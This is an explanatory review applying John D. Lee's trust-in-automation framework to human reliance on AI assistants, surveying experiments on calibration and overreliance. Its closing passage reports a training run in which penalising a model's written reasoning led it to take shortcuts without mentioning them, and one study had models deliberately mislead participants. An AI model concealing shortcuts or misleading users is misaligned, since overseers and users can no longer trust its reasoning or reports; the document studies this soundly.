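# John D. Lee's Framework of Trust in Automation, Applied to Human Oversight of AI

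## Trust, reliance and calibration in Lee's framework

Human-factors engineering is the study of how people work with machines and how to design machines that suit their users. Much of the field deals with automation, such as autopilots, process controllers, navigation systems and, more recently, AI systems that answer questions and carry out tasks. Automation makes mistakes, so the person using it has to judge when to depend on it and when to step in. Researchers who work on trust in automation study how people make that judgement and why they often get it wrong.

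John D. Lee is a professor of industrial and systems engineering. His research has covered trust in drones, ships, highly automated vehicles and deep space exploration, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *John Lee* page. In 2004, while at the University of Iowa, he and Katrina See published a review that supplied much of the vocabulary researchers now use for trust in AI.

### Misuse and disuse

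In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See wanted to explain why people rely on automation too much in some cases and too little in others. Their example of too much reliance is the cruise ship Royal Majesty. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of too little reliance comes from paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost part of their potential benefit.

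The terms for these failures, misuse and disuse, come from an earlier paper by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley. Misuse is relying on automation where its assumptions do not hold, usually without noticing that they have failed. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped. In AI policy, "misuse" tends to mean deliberate harm by a bad actor, but here it implies no ill intent. The Royal Majesty's crew, for example, wanted to stay on course. Lee and See treat reliance as a choice between switching automation on and leaving it off, but they admit that this is a simplification, since real systems have many modes and reliance comes in degrees.

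Trust is central to their explanation because automation and the situations it is used in are complex. Nobody on a ship's bridge can work through everything a navigation system is doing, and no procedure covers every situation. Trust lets a person act without fully understanding the machine, but it can be misplaced.

### From belief to behaviour

Earlier researchers had variously defined trust as an expectation about what another party would do, a willingness to be vulnerable to that party, or the vulnerable state itself. Lee and See define it as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent may be a human or a machine, and trust is relevant only when the person depends on it for something.

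They place this attitude in a chain borrowed from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which information and experience lead to beliefs, beliefs to an attitude, the attitude to an intention, and the intention to behaviour. For example, a ship's officer who has seen the navigation system hold its course on every earlier voyage believes that it holds its course reliably (the belief). The officer feels comfortable with the system (trust, the attitude), plans to leave the navigation to it tonight (the intention), and does so (reliance, the behaviour).

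The distinction between trust, intention and behaviour matters because other factors affect each step. An operator's intention to rely on automation also depends on workload, perceived risk, the effort of setting the automation up and, above all, self-confidence. Operators tend to work by hand when they have little trust in an automatic controller and great confidence in their manual skill, and lean towards the controller when they lack that confidence. In one study that Lee and See review, errors by a car navigation aid reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a city they knew than in an unfamiliar one. In another, people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that copied their behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did. Whether intention leads to behaviour depends mainly on time, since an operator may trust the automation and intend to use it but not have time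 to engage it.

A person can rely on a system without trusting it much, or trust it without relying on it. When people accept a machine's output, they are relying on it, but concluding anything about their trust requires more evidence. The same applies to most studies of appropriate reliance on AI advice, which count acceptances and rejections.

Reliance also affects trust. People learn what automation can do largely by using it, so an operator who distrusts a controller and leaves it off has few chances to discover that it has improved. Lee and See suggest that this feedback loop may help explain why small differences in initial trust can lead one operator to use fully automatic control and another to use fully manual control.

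### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Trust is appropriate when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See show this on a graph with the automation's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis. Trust equals capability along the diagonal. The area above the diagonal is overtrust, which leads to misuse, and the area below it is distrust, which leads to disuse. Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches the automation's capability.

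Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a wide range of capability on the horizontal axis corresponds to a narrow range of trust on the vertical axis. With no resolution at all, trust is a flat line that crosses the diagonal once, so a person trusts systems at one level of capability appropriately, overtrusts all less capable systems and distrusts all more capable ones.

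Specificity, which the graph does not show, is how far trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. Functional specificity is high when a person trusts each function or mode according to its own capability, and low when they have one level of trust for the whole system. Temporal specificity is high when trust changes with capability from one moment or situation to the next.

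An invented case shows how these can differ. Suppose an AI assistant gets 95 of every 100 summaries right but only 55 of every 100 citations. Suppose also that trust can be measured on the same scale, which is a generous assumption. Three people use the assistant.

| User | Trust in its summaries (capability 95) | Trust in its citations (capability 55) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 75 | Distrusts the summaries by 20 points and overtrusts the citations by 20 |
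| B | 78 | 72 | Tells the two functions apart, but turns a 40-point gap in capability into a 6-point gap in trust |
| C | 60 | 20 | Resolves the 40-point gap perfectly and distrusts both functions by 35 points |

If User A asks for summaries and citations equally often, the assistant is right 75% of the time overall, and A's trust in it as a whole is perfectly calibrated. But that trust is too low for summaries and too high for citations, so A will probably waste time rereading documents that the assistant has summarised well, and paste in references that do not exist. A lacks functional specificity. B has some functional specificity but poor resolution, and C has functional specificity and good resolution but is badly calibrated. A survey question such as "how much do you trust this assistant?" would make A look like the best user of the three.

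Now suppose the developer updates the assistant and its citations become reliable. How soon does trust catch up? Experiments by Lee and Neville Moray with a simulated process plant suggest that trust has inertia. Lee and See report that a first-order differential equation can describe the change. The simplest equation of that type is

$$\frac{dT}{dt}=\frac{C-T}{\tau}$$

where $T$ is trust, $C$ is the trust that present performance warrants, and $\tau$ is a time constant. Trust moves fastest when the gap is widest and then slows down. If $\tau$ were ten working sessions, a user would have closed about 63% of the gap after ten sessions. Lee and See identify the time constant with temporal specificity: the longer it is, the longer a person goes on trusting a version of the system that has gone. The time-series model accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in operators' patterns of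 reliance, which is a lot for a model of human behaviour, though these were operators of one kind of simulated plant.

### Performance, process and purpose

Trust needs something to rest on, and Lee and See sort the possible grounds into three kinds of information.

Performance is what the automation does now and has done in the past, including how reliable and predictable it is. Process is how it works, particularly whether its algorithms suit the situation and can achieve the operator's goals. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the person is using it within the range the designers intended. These categories adapt ability, integrity and benevolence from older work on trust between people. Purpose corresponds to benevolence, which is hard to apply to automation because a machine has no intentions of its own, so Lee and See treat automation as carrying its designers' intentions.

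A person can infer one kind of information from another. Someone who knows how a controller works can estimate how it will perform in untested conditions, and someone who has watched it for months can guess at the mechanism. Trust based on several kinds of information is fairly stable. Trust based on only one is fragile, because if that basis fails, the person has no other way to make sense of what happened.

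Suppose user A trusts the assistant's citations only because the last ten were correct, and the eleventh is made up. A cannot tell whether this was a rare error or the normal behaviour of a system that produces plausible references without looking them up, and may well give up on the summaries too. Trust that rests only on purpose also has a weakness. In one experiment, operators who had read a description of what the automation was for began with strong faith in it, before they had seen it do much. Other work that Lee and See cite found that people who expect perfection can stop using automation once they discover it is imperfect.

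The direct evidence that trust with a single basis is fragile comes mostly from studies of relationships between people, and Lee and See advise care in applying such findings to machines. But some results from automation suggest the same. A small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large fault with a constant error, and people went on relying on faulty automation when they knew about the fault beforehand. Understanding the fault helped in both cases. Stable trust can still be misplaced, and a person who has three reasons for overtrusting a system will be harder to correct than a person who has one.

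Lee and See argue that people form trust partly by analysis, partly by placing a system in a familiar category, and above all by feeling, which influences the other two. Making the information available is therefore not enough, so their advice to designers covers both what a system discloses and how it presents its capabilities.

### What Lee has said about generative AI

Lee's public statements on generative AI are brief. In April 2025 he gave a talk on cognitive engineering and AI in NC State's *Seminar Series* (2025). Cognitive engineering is the branch of human factors that deals with thinking and decision-making at work. In the abstract, Lee says that large language models can augment or even replace people in many roles, and he names three challenges for human-AI interaction: the tradeoff between efficiency and engagement, alignment with individuals' goals and values, and "uncertainty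 negotiation". He says these challenges help explain why trust has become a central concern in AI design, but does not define them further. He gives an AI textbook tutor and a "reviewer-critic" as examples, and introduces a preliminary scheme of "layers and slices" for describing generative AI as a design material.

Lee sounds more worried in *AI and Front-line Workers*, an undated set of slides on the National Academies' website. He uses a distinction from Shoshana Zuboff, whose field research is also the source of the paper-mill case. Computers can automate work, or they can "informate" it by giving workers more information about what they are doing. Lee asks how to informate while avoiding overtrust, complacency and deskilling. He also asks whether AI might enable a "Dunning-Kruger spiral", named after the psychological finding that people with little skill tend to overrate themselves,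 and adds "Glib, overconfident superficial understanding". These are questions for discussion, and the slides include no data on whether such a spiral is happening.

In 2023, Lee and Erin Chiou revised the framework to put more weight on how a system responds to the person. Lee also co-authored a 2025 study of how information about an AI's uncertainty affects pharmacists' trust in automated pill recognition. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's programme, *Creating AI that Works for People*, lists him on an October panel about allocating responsibility between people and AI.

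### Untrained users and unrestricted tasks

All the experiments behind the 2004 review predate generative AI, and their findings may not carry over to it. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026) make this objection from within human factors in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*. They argue that researchers established the classic automation effects only in trained operators working in bounded domains. One of these is the "lumberjack effect", in which the more a system automates, the worse people cope when it fails. Generative AI does every stage of a mental task at once, from gathering information to specifying an action, for nearly a billion untrained people, on any subject. Pak and colleagues say it is an open empirical question whether the old effects persist, grow or change under those conditions. Powers, Urquhart and colleagues (2025), in *What's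 it like to trust an LLM*, likewise describe the public as unprepared for these systems, and fear widespread loss of skill.

The objection is a good one, but its point about training is weaker than its point about domains. Experiments had found that people who monitored highly reliable automation while doing other tasks missed its failures. In the 1990s, some suspected that this might have been because the participants were inexperienced or the failures unrealistically frequent. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore tested highly experienced pilots, and a further study made the faults infrequent. Lee and See report that the findings were the same. Since expertise did not solve the problem, it would be odd if inexperience did. Training does change how much people rely on automation, though sometimes in unexpected ways. In another study, students were more self-confident than pilots and less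 willing to hand tasks to automation.

Lee's framework is harder to apply to AI systems with unrestricted tasks. An experimenter can set a pump controller's capability and an operator can learn it, but an assistant's capability differs for every kind of request. Its user may never discover that a citation was false, so the feedback that corrects trust in a process plant is often missing. Purpose also gives less guidance, because knowing that the designers meant the system for almost anything does not tell users where to stop relying on it. The numbers from the older experiments should not be carried over, since even in bounded domains, estimates of the reliability below which trust collapses ranged from 60% to 90%.

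What survives is the set of distinctions. Trust is still different from reliance whoever the user is, and overtrust is still trust above what capability warrants. Lee and See expected trust to matter most where people cannot evaluate all the options and have to adapt to the unexpected, which describes someone using a chatbot at least as well as someone running a pasteurisation plant. Functional specificity, a refinement when a plant had a few controllers, becomes the main thing to get right when one system does everything. Calibration survives as a concept but gets harder to measure. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, a recent study that keeps the 2004 definition, *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*

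 illustrates the difficulty: assessing calibration directly takes independent evidence of how well the system performs, and because the study had none, it asked users to judge their own calibration.

In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about ChatGPT and its hallucinations (plausible but false output). Asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a minor loss and 31% a significant one. About 11% said they consciously adjust their trust to the situation. They were recruited through a university's channels, LinkedIn and e-mail, and 82% of respondents already knew about hallucinations, so the wider public may well be less careful.

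Ryser and colleagues read these answers as context-sensitive calibration, which seems only partly right. One respondent trusts the output completely when a mistake would not matter, and 70–80% when the answer has to be correct. But higher stakes do not make the assistant less accurate. In Lee and See's terms, this person's trust may stay the same while perceived risk changes the intention to rely.

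## Appropriate reliance on AI advice and the evidence of overreliance

Most experiments on AI advice measure reliance, not trust, and the two are only loosely related. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more trust in an AI system followed its recommendations more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so their questionnaire answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they did so.

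### Four outcomes and two rates

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that Lee and See gave misuse and disuse as examples of inappropriate reliance but never defined appropriate reliance. Some later automation researchers defined it by overall performance, so that if a machine is right 99% of the time and its operator 50%, the operator should always rely on the machine. This is sensible when nobody can tell the machine's errors from its successes. But if the errors have a pattern, a person who can spot some of them may do better by deciding case by case than either the machine or the person would alone. Research on AI advice has mostly adopted this case-by-case standard, which defines appropriate reliance as accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. Terms still vary, and Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2024) found no single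 agreed definition even of appropriate trust in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*.

To measure reliance, researchers borrowed a design from older psychology experiments on advice between people. The participant answers a question, sees the AI's advice, and answers again. The first answer is essential. Without it, an experimenter who sees a participant give the AI's answer cannot tell whether the AI changed the participant's mind or happened to agree with it. Schemmer and colleagues therefore leave out every case in which the first answer and the advice agree. Four outcomes remain:

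| | Person switches to the advice | Person keeps the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right, first answer wrong | Correct AI reliance | Underreliance |
| Advice wrong, first answer right | Overreliance | Correct self-reliance |

Each row gives a rate:

$$\text{relative AI reliance}=\frac{\text{switches to right advice}}{\text{cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance}=\frac{\text{refusals of wrong advice}}{\text{cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong}}$$

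Someone who accepts all AI advice scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, and someone who never changes their initial answer scores the reverse. A person who could always tell good advice from bad would score 100% on both.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance. Ten used these rates, ten used a simpler definition that compares only the advice with the final answer, and two used a third scheme. Suppose a participant starts with a wrong answer, gets wrong advice that agrees with it, and keeps that answer. This is overreliance under the simpler definition, but Schemmer and colleagues do not count it, because the advice changed nothing. Rates of overreliance from different papers are therefore often not comparable.

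### One hundred questions

Suppose an assistant answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a person answering for themselves is right 60% of the time, whichever questions they choose.

| What the person does | Right answers taken from the assistant | Right answers of their own | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Rejects 20 answers at random | 64 | 12 | 76 |
| Rejects 20 answers, 12 of them wrong | 72 | 12 | 84 |

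The people who score 76 and 84 both accept 80% of the advice, and both might correctly say that the assistant is right about 80% of the time. Their scores differ by eight points because they reject different answers, which is a difference in resolution and specificity rather than overall calibration.

Rejecting an answer helps only when the person is more likely than the assistant to be right on that question. Here the person replaces 20 answers and gets 12 right, so the rejections leave the score unchanged if 8 of the assistant's 20 answers were wrong. A more accurate assistant makes it harder to raise the score by rejecting answers. If the assistant were right on 95 questions, a person who rejected 20 answers, including all five wrong ones, and again got 12 right would score 92, three less than by accepting every answer.

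Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definition leads to contradictions. The person who scores 76 is an example. This person does worse than the assistant alone, which suggests they should have relied on it more, but 16 of their 24 mistakes came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests they should have relied on it less.

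Guo and colleagues avoid the contradiction by comparing the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and picks whichever answer, the person's or the AI's, is more likely to pay off. They then separate two losses:

$$\text{reliance loss}=\frac{R-R_m}{R-R_0}\qquad\text{discrimination loss}=\frac{R_m-B}{R-R_0}$$

$R$ is the ideal decision-maker's score, and $R_m$ is the score they would get if they had to accept the AI's advice as often as the real person does. $B$ is the real person's score, and $R_0$ is the higher of the scores that the AI and the person would each get alone. Reliance loss comes from relying on the AI too much or too little overall, and discrimination loss comes from relying on it in the wrong cases.

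Suppose that the ideal decision-maker could spot all 20 of the assistant's mistakes and would score 92. Combining person and assistant could then gain at most 12 points over the assistant's 80. The person who accepts everything misses all 12 through reliance loss. The people who reject 20 answers have no reliance loss, since 20 is the right number to reject, but they lose 16 and 8 points by rejecting the wrong ones. (This simplifies the method, which counts only questions where the person and the AI disagree.)

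Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which online workers answered questions from a law-school admission test with an AI about as accurate as they were. The workers relied on the AI more than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions, so a general warning to be more sceptical would have helped them very little. The size of this discrimination loss is uncertain because the main calculation gives the ideal decision-maker something close to hindsight, but a more conservative version led to the same conclusions.

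### Learning that an assistant is wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test whether people can learn how reliable an assistant is by talking to it. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five questions with an adviser, usually a language model, and answered those five again.

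The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often participants gave way.

In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. The fifth conversation was about a question they were unsure of. They deferred to the model 95% of the time if it had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time and 61% if it had always been wrong. In the second experiment, 128 students had the same conversations but never learned the correct answers. They deferred 90%, 88% and 89% of the time, in the same order.

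The third experiment combined the two, with 420 students whom the researchers assigned at random to receive feedback or not. It dropped the half-right assistant and made the last question harder to lose. Each participant now discussed the question on which they were most confidently right, with an average confidence of 95%, and the model argued for the wrong answer. These are the results for participants who had conversations:

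| The model's record | Gave way, with feedback | Gave way, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

The difference between 38% and 48% is not statistically significant, so there is no sign that people preferred the bad assistant. They had not learned that it was bad because, unlike the operators of Lee and Moray's process plant, they had no results to learn from.

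The 67% matters as much as the 48%. All these participants began with a right answer, so everyone who switched to the assistant's wrong answer was overrelying. Those who had seen a reliable assistant proved right four times had good reason to trust it, and two-thirds of them accepted its first wrong answer. They had learned from feedback how reliable the assistant was in general, but this did not help them judge that particular answer.

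Knowing the subject might help people tell good advice from bad. When Jones and colleagues pooled the experiments, they found that if participants were 90% confident in their first answer, models were about 17 percentage points more persuasive when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. At 50% confidence, this advantage almost vanished. But 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

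Participants also relied on advice they had little trust in. In the first experiment, they rated the always-wrong model 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but still deferred to it 61% of the time. They also could not tell why it was wrong, rating honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely, although the researchers had told the model to mislead them. Jones and colleagues worry that people will mistake a system working against them for one that makes innocent errors, and so respond with too little caution.

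The fourth experiment compared a language model with human advisers. The 263 decision-makers were American adults recruited online, and all received feedback. They ended up with the model's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. This gap appeared in the first conversation, before either adviser had a track record. By the last conversation, participants deferred 90% of the time to a model that had always been right and 55% of the time to one that had been right half the time, whereas a human adviser's record made no significant difference. The result does not show that people would prefer a chatbot to a human expert, because the human advisers were other participants who had to argue for an assigned answer, often one they had rejected themselves. Their messages were also about a quarter as long as the model's.

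These percentages may not apply to everyday use. The evidence about missing feedback comes only from students at one American university, since everyone in the older sample received feedback. Participants had five short conversations in one session, about hard questions of which they got roughly half right, and earned nothing for accuracy. The models (GPT-4.5, since withdrawn, and GPT-5) were instructed to persuade, and shifted opinion far more than models do in most persuasion experiments. An assistant that gives wrong answers by mistake might be less convincing. But users get no feedback on many real questions for months, if ever, and the experiments without feedback are more realistic in that respect.

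### Professionals given wrong advice

Students with nothing at stake may not try very hard. Physicians know their subject and are used to checking, so one might expect them to resist bad advice better.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, the 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received suggestions into which the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT. Those who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, even though they had been trained and were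 free to ignore the tool.

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that gives a better idea of how experience matters. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the system a good reputation, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were misled much less often, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

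Both studies compare wrong advice with right advice, and neither figure shows how the same doctors would have done with no advice. Part of each drop therefore comes from losing the help of right advice rather than from being harmed by wrong advice.

The people who benefit most from good advice may also be the most easily harmed by bad advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggested diagnoses of rare blood diseases improved the performance of less experienced physicians but not of specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of that improvement.

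### Good advice rejected

People sometimes rely on AI too little. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 200 people recruited online judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Those who saw only the AI's verdict kept a correct first answer 72% of the time when the AI was wrong, but they changed an incorrect one only 30% of the time when the AI was right.

The researchers chose the reviews so that half of the AI's verdicts were wrong, which made accepting every verdict a poor strategy in the experiment. Ordinarily, however, the AI was right on 86% of reviews, and participants working alone were right on about 55%. If participants treated its advice in ordinary use as they did in the experiment, and if its errors were independent of theirs, they would be right on roughly 65% of reviews, about 21 points lower than if they accepted every verdict.

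The form of the advice probably helps explain why these participants resisted an AI when Jones and colleagues' students gave way so easily. The hotel-review participants saw only a verdict, with no argument for it. In their third experiment, Jones and colleagues gave some participants a one-line hint instead of a conversation. The hints changed minds 17% of the time, compared with 42% for conversations. Other studies fall in between, so no single rate of overreliance describes people in general. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), for example, participants overrode incorrect advice about 38% to 40% of the time.

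Professionals leave good advice unused as well. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases, some with a language model and some with only conventional resources. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians who had it therefore missed most of the possible gain, though it is unclear from the scores whether they rejected its suggestions or failed to ask it the right questions. Some later trials found more benefit, and *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* suggests that AI-literacy training may help. But given what happened in Pakistan, training may help physicians use good advice without protecting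 them from bad advice.

### Whether people and AI do better together

Experiments have found results in both directions, so averages over many of them are useful. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, mostly with AI that was not generative. In October 2026, the same researchers published a much larger one in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They had AI agents find the papers and extract the results, which gave them 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Their measure, Hedges' $g$, expresses a difference in performance in standard deviations.

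| Comparison | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, against the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

On average, then, people do better with AI than without it, but the combination does worse than the better of the two alone. The person in the 100-question example likewise scored 76 with the assistant's help, more than their 60 alone but less than the assistant's 80.

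The 2024 analysis had given some reason to hope that this loss was fading. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that it found no overall effect in either direction in studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. The new result counts against that hope, although it rests on just 171 effect sizes because most experimenters never tested the AI alone.

The averages do not separate overreliance from underreliance. However, on questions with right and wrong answers, a team can score below its AI only if the person replaces more of the AI's right answers than they correct wrong ones. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that in the 2024 findings, human involvement often made the result worse when the AI was already better than the person. This case will become more common as AI systems overtake people at more tasks.

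The average is a poor guide to any particular use, because results varied greatly between experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, but they warn that this may reflect other features of those experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a reanalysis of the 2024 data, suggests that feedback on outcomes, together with explanations, is a promising way to improve joint performance. That fits what Jones and colleagues found about feedback.

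### What tasks with known answers leave out

All these measures require a known right answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) observes that there may not be one for personal and moral advice. Without one, nobody can sort acceptances into appropriate and inappropriate. Even on factual matters, a long reply from a language model is harder to score than a verdict on a hotel review, because a user may keep two paragraphs, rewrite a third and ignore the rest. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes appropriate reliance as harder to measure than acceptance or rejection.

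The standard design also makes participants commit to an answer before they see any advice. People often ask an assistant because they have no answer of their own, and Schemmer and colleagues' two rates are undefined in those cases. Participants are rarely the people who would do the job. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, and seven used simulated AI.

AI advice in laboratory experiments is also wrong unusually often, because experimenters need enough errors to study. Half of the advice about hotel reviews was wrong, as was almost a quarter of the advice to the radiologists. In ordinary use, a good assistant may answer hundreds of questions without a serious mistake, and the older automation research found that rare failures are easy to miss. Experiments with frequent errors may therefore make people look more vigilant than they would be at work. The experiments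 also end within about an hour, too soon to show whether people who rely on an assistant for years keep the knowledge needed to catch its mistakes.

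## Making an AI system's capabilities visible

Lee and See end their review with tentative advice for designers. Designers should aim for appropriate trust, not greater trust. They should show how the automation has performed and how its performance depends on the situation. They should also reveal how it works by showing intermediate results that operators can follow, simplify it where possible, and explain its purpose in terms of the user's goals.

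Lee and See distinguish trustworthy automation, which performs efficiently and reliably, from trustable automation, whose capabilities people can judge accurately. These goals can conflict because the best algorithm may be too complex to understand. Lee and See suggest that a simpler, less capable algorithm might sometimes do better because operators know when to rely on it. Large language models are an extreme case because nobody can follow their calculations. A model simple enough to follow would lose most of its abilities, so designers have to find other ways to show users what large language models can do.

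A useful display has to lower reliance on the assistant's wrong answers without lowering reliance on its right ones. Reducing overreliance alone is easy, since removing the assistant would eliminate it.

### Performance: how likely an answer is to be right

Lee and See cite a study in which pilots used a display that predicted the movements of aircraft. Knowing that the display was not completely reliable helped the pilots calibrate their trust and divide their attention between the predictions and the raw data. But users of an AI assistant also need to know how likely a particular answer is to be right.

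Language models contain some of this information, because they assign probabilities to possible answers. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how much of it reaches users. In their experiments, 301 people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' own probabilities on two measures. One is expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

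$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{conf}_m-\text{acc}_m\right|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$, $N$ is the total number of answers, $\text{conf}_m$ is the group's average confidence and $\text{acc}_m$ is the share of its answers that were right. The other measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The first measure corresponds roughly to Lee and See's calibration, and AUC to their resolution.

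The models' probabilities had AUCs between 0.75 and 0.78. People reading the models' ordinary explanations reached only about 0.59 to 0.60 and were much less well calibrated. On the multiple-choice questions, their poor calibration was mainly due to overestimating the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at spotting errors. The size of the overestimate may not carry over to everyday use, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50% to 63% right.

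In a second set of experiments, the answers opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People were more confident in an answer when its opening sounded more certain. Both gaps narrowed when the wording matched the model's probability. However, the researchers selected these matching cases afterwards. Participants had seen the phrases regardless of the model's probability, so no group used an assistant that consistently matched its wording to it.

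Participants answered multiple-choice questions after seeing a model's answer. Matching the answer's wording to the model's confidence helped them judge the models better but did not raise their scores. Most knew too little to improve on a doubtful answer. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Expressions of uncertainty are probably more useful to someone who can look the answer up or ask an expert.

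Showing a confidence percentage does not solve the problem either. In experiments in Srinivasan and Thomason's *Adjust for Trust* (2026), 20 doctors diagnosed written cases with a simulated assistant that gave a well-calibrated confidence percentage with each suggestion. They learned the correct diagnosis after every case. Their general trust in the assistant still affected how they responded to individual suggestions. When they had first disagreed with the assistant and it was wrong, they switched to its diagnosis 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if their trust was lower. When it was right, they rejected its diagnosis 68% of the time if their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

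### Process: explanations and sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no style questions and prepared answers from a fictional assistant that was right half the time. Each answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both, or neither.

| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
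|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, so when answers came without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones. Adding explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Only sources raised agreement with right answers while lowering it with wrong ones.

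The best combination depends on the assistant's accuracy. If these rates held at every level of accuracy, people would score highest with sources alone when the assistant was right less than about 57% of the time. Above that, they would do better with both sources and an explanation, since the extra right answers they accepted would outweigh the extra wrong ones.

Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not click. Those who clicked also spent about twice as long on each question, but they chose to click and may have been more careful anyway. The sources in Kim and colleagues' study were real and relevant. Invented or irrelevant ones might make a wrong answer more convincing, particularly to the many people who never open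 them.

People also agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7% of the time, against 83.3% when it was consistent). One explanation included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained contradictions, which arose by chance, so differences between the questions might account for some of the effect.

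### Why displayed reasoning can mislead

Kim and colleagues produced Theta's wrong explanations by asking ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct. ChatGPT gave fluent reasons, which shows that a plausible explanation reveals little about where an answer came from. Yet many of the 16 participants in an earlier study by the same researchers thought ChatGPT's explanations at least partly described how it had reached its answers.

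Many assistants now also display the reasoning they write before answering. This resembles Lee and See's recommendation to show operators the automation's intermediate results. A plant controller uses the intermediate values it displays, but training can change a model's written reasoning without changing the behaviour that the reasoning is supposed to describe.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A model can avoid such a penalty either by not taking the shortcut or by not writing about it. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it had improved far more than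 it had. Google cites this as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

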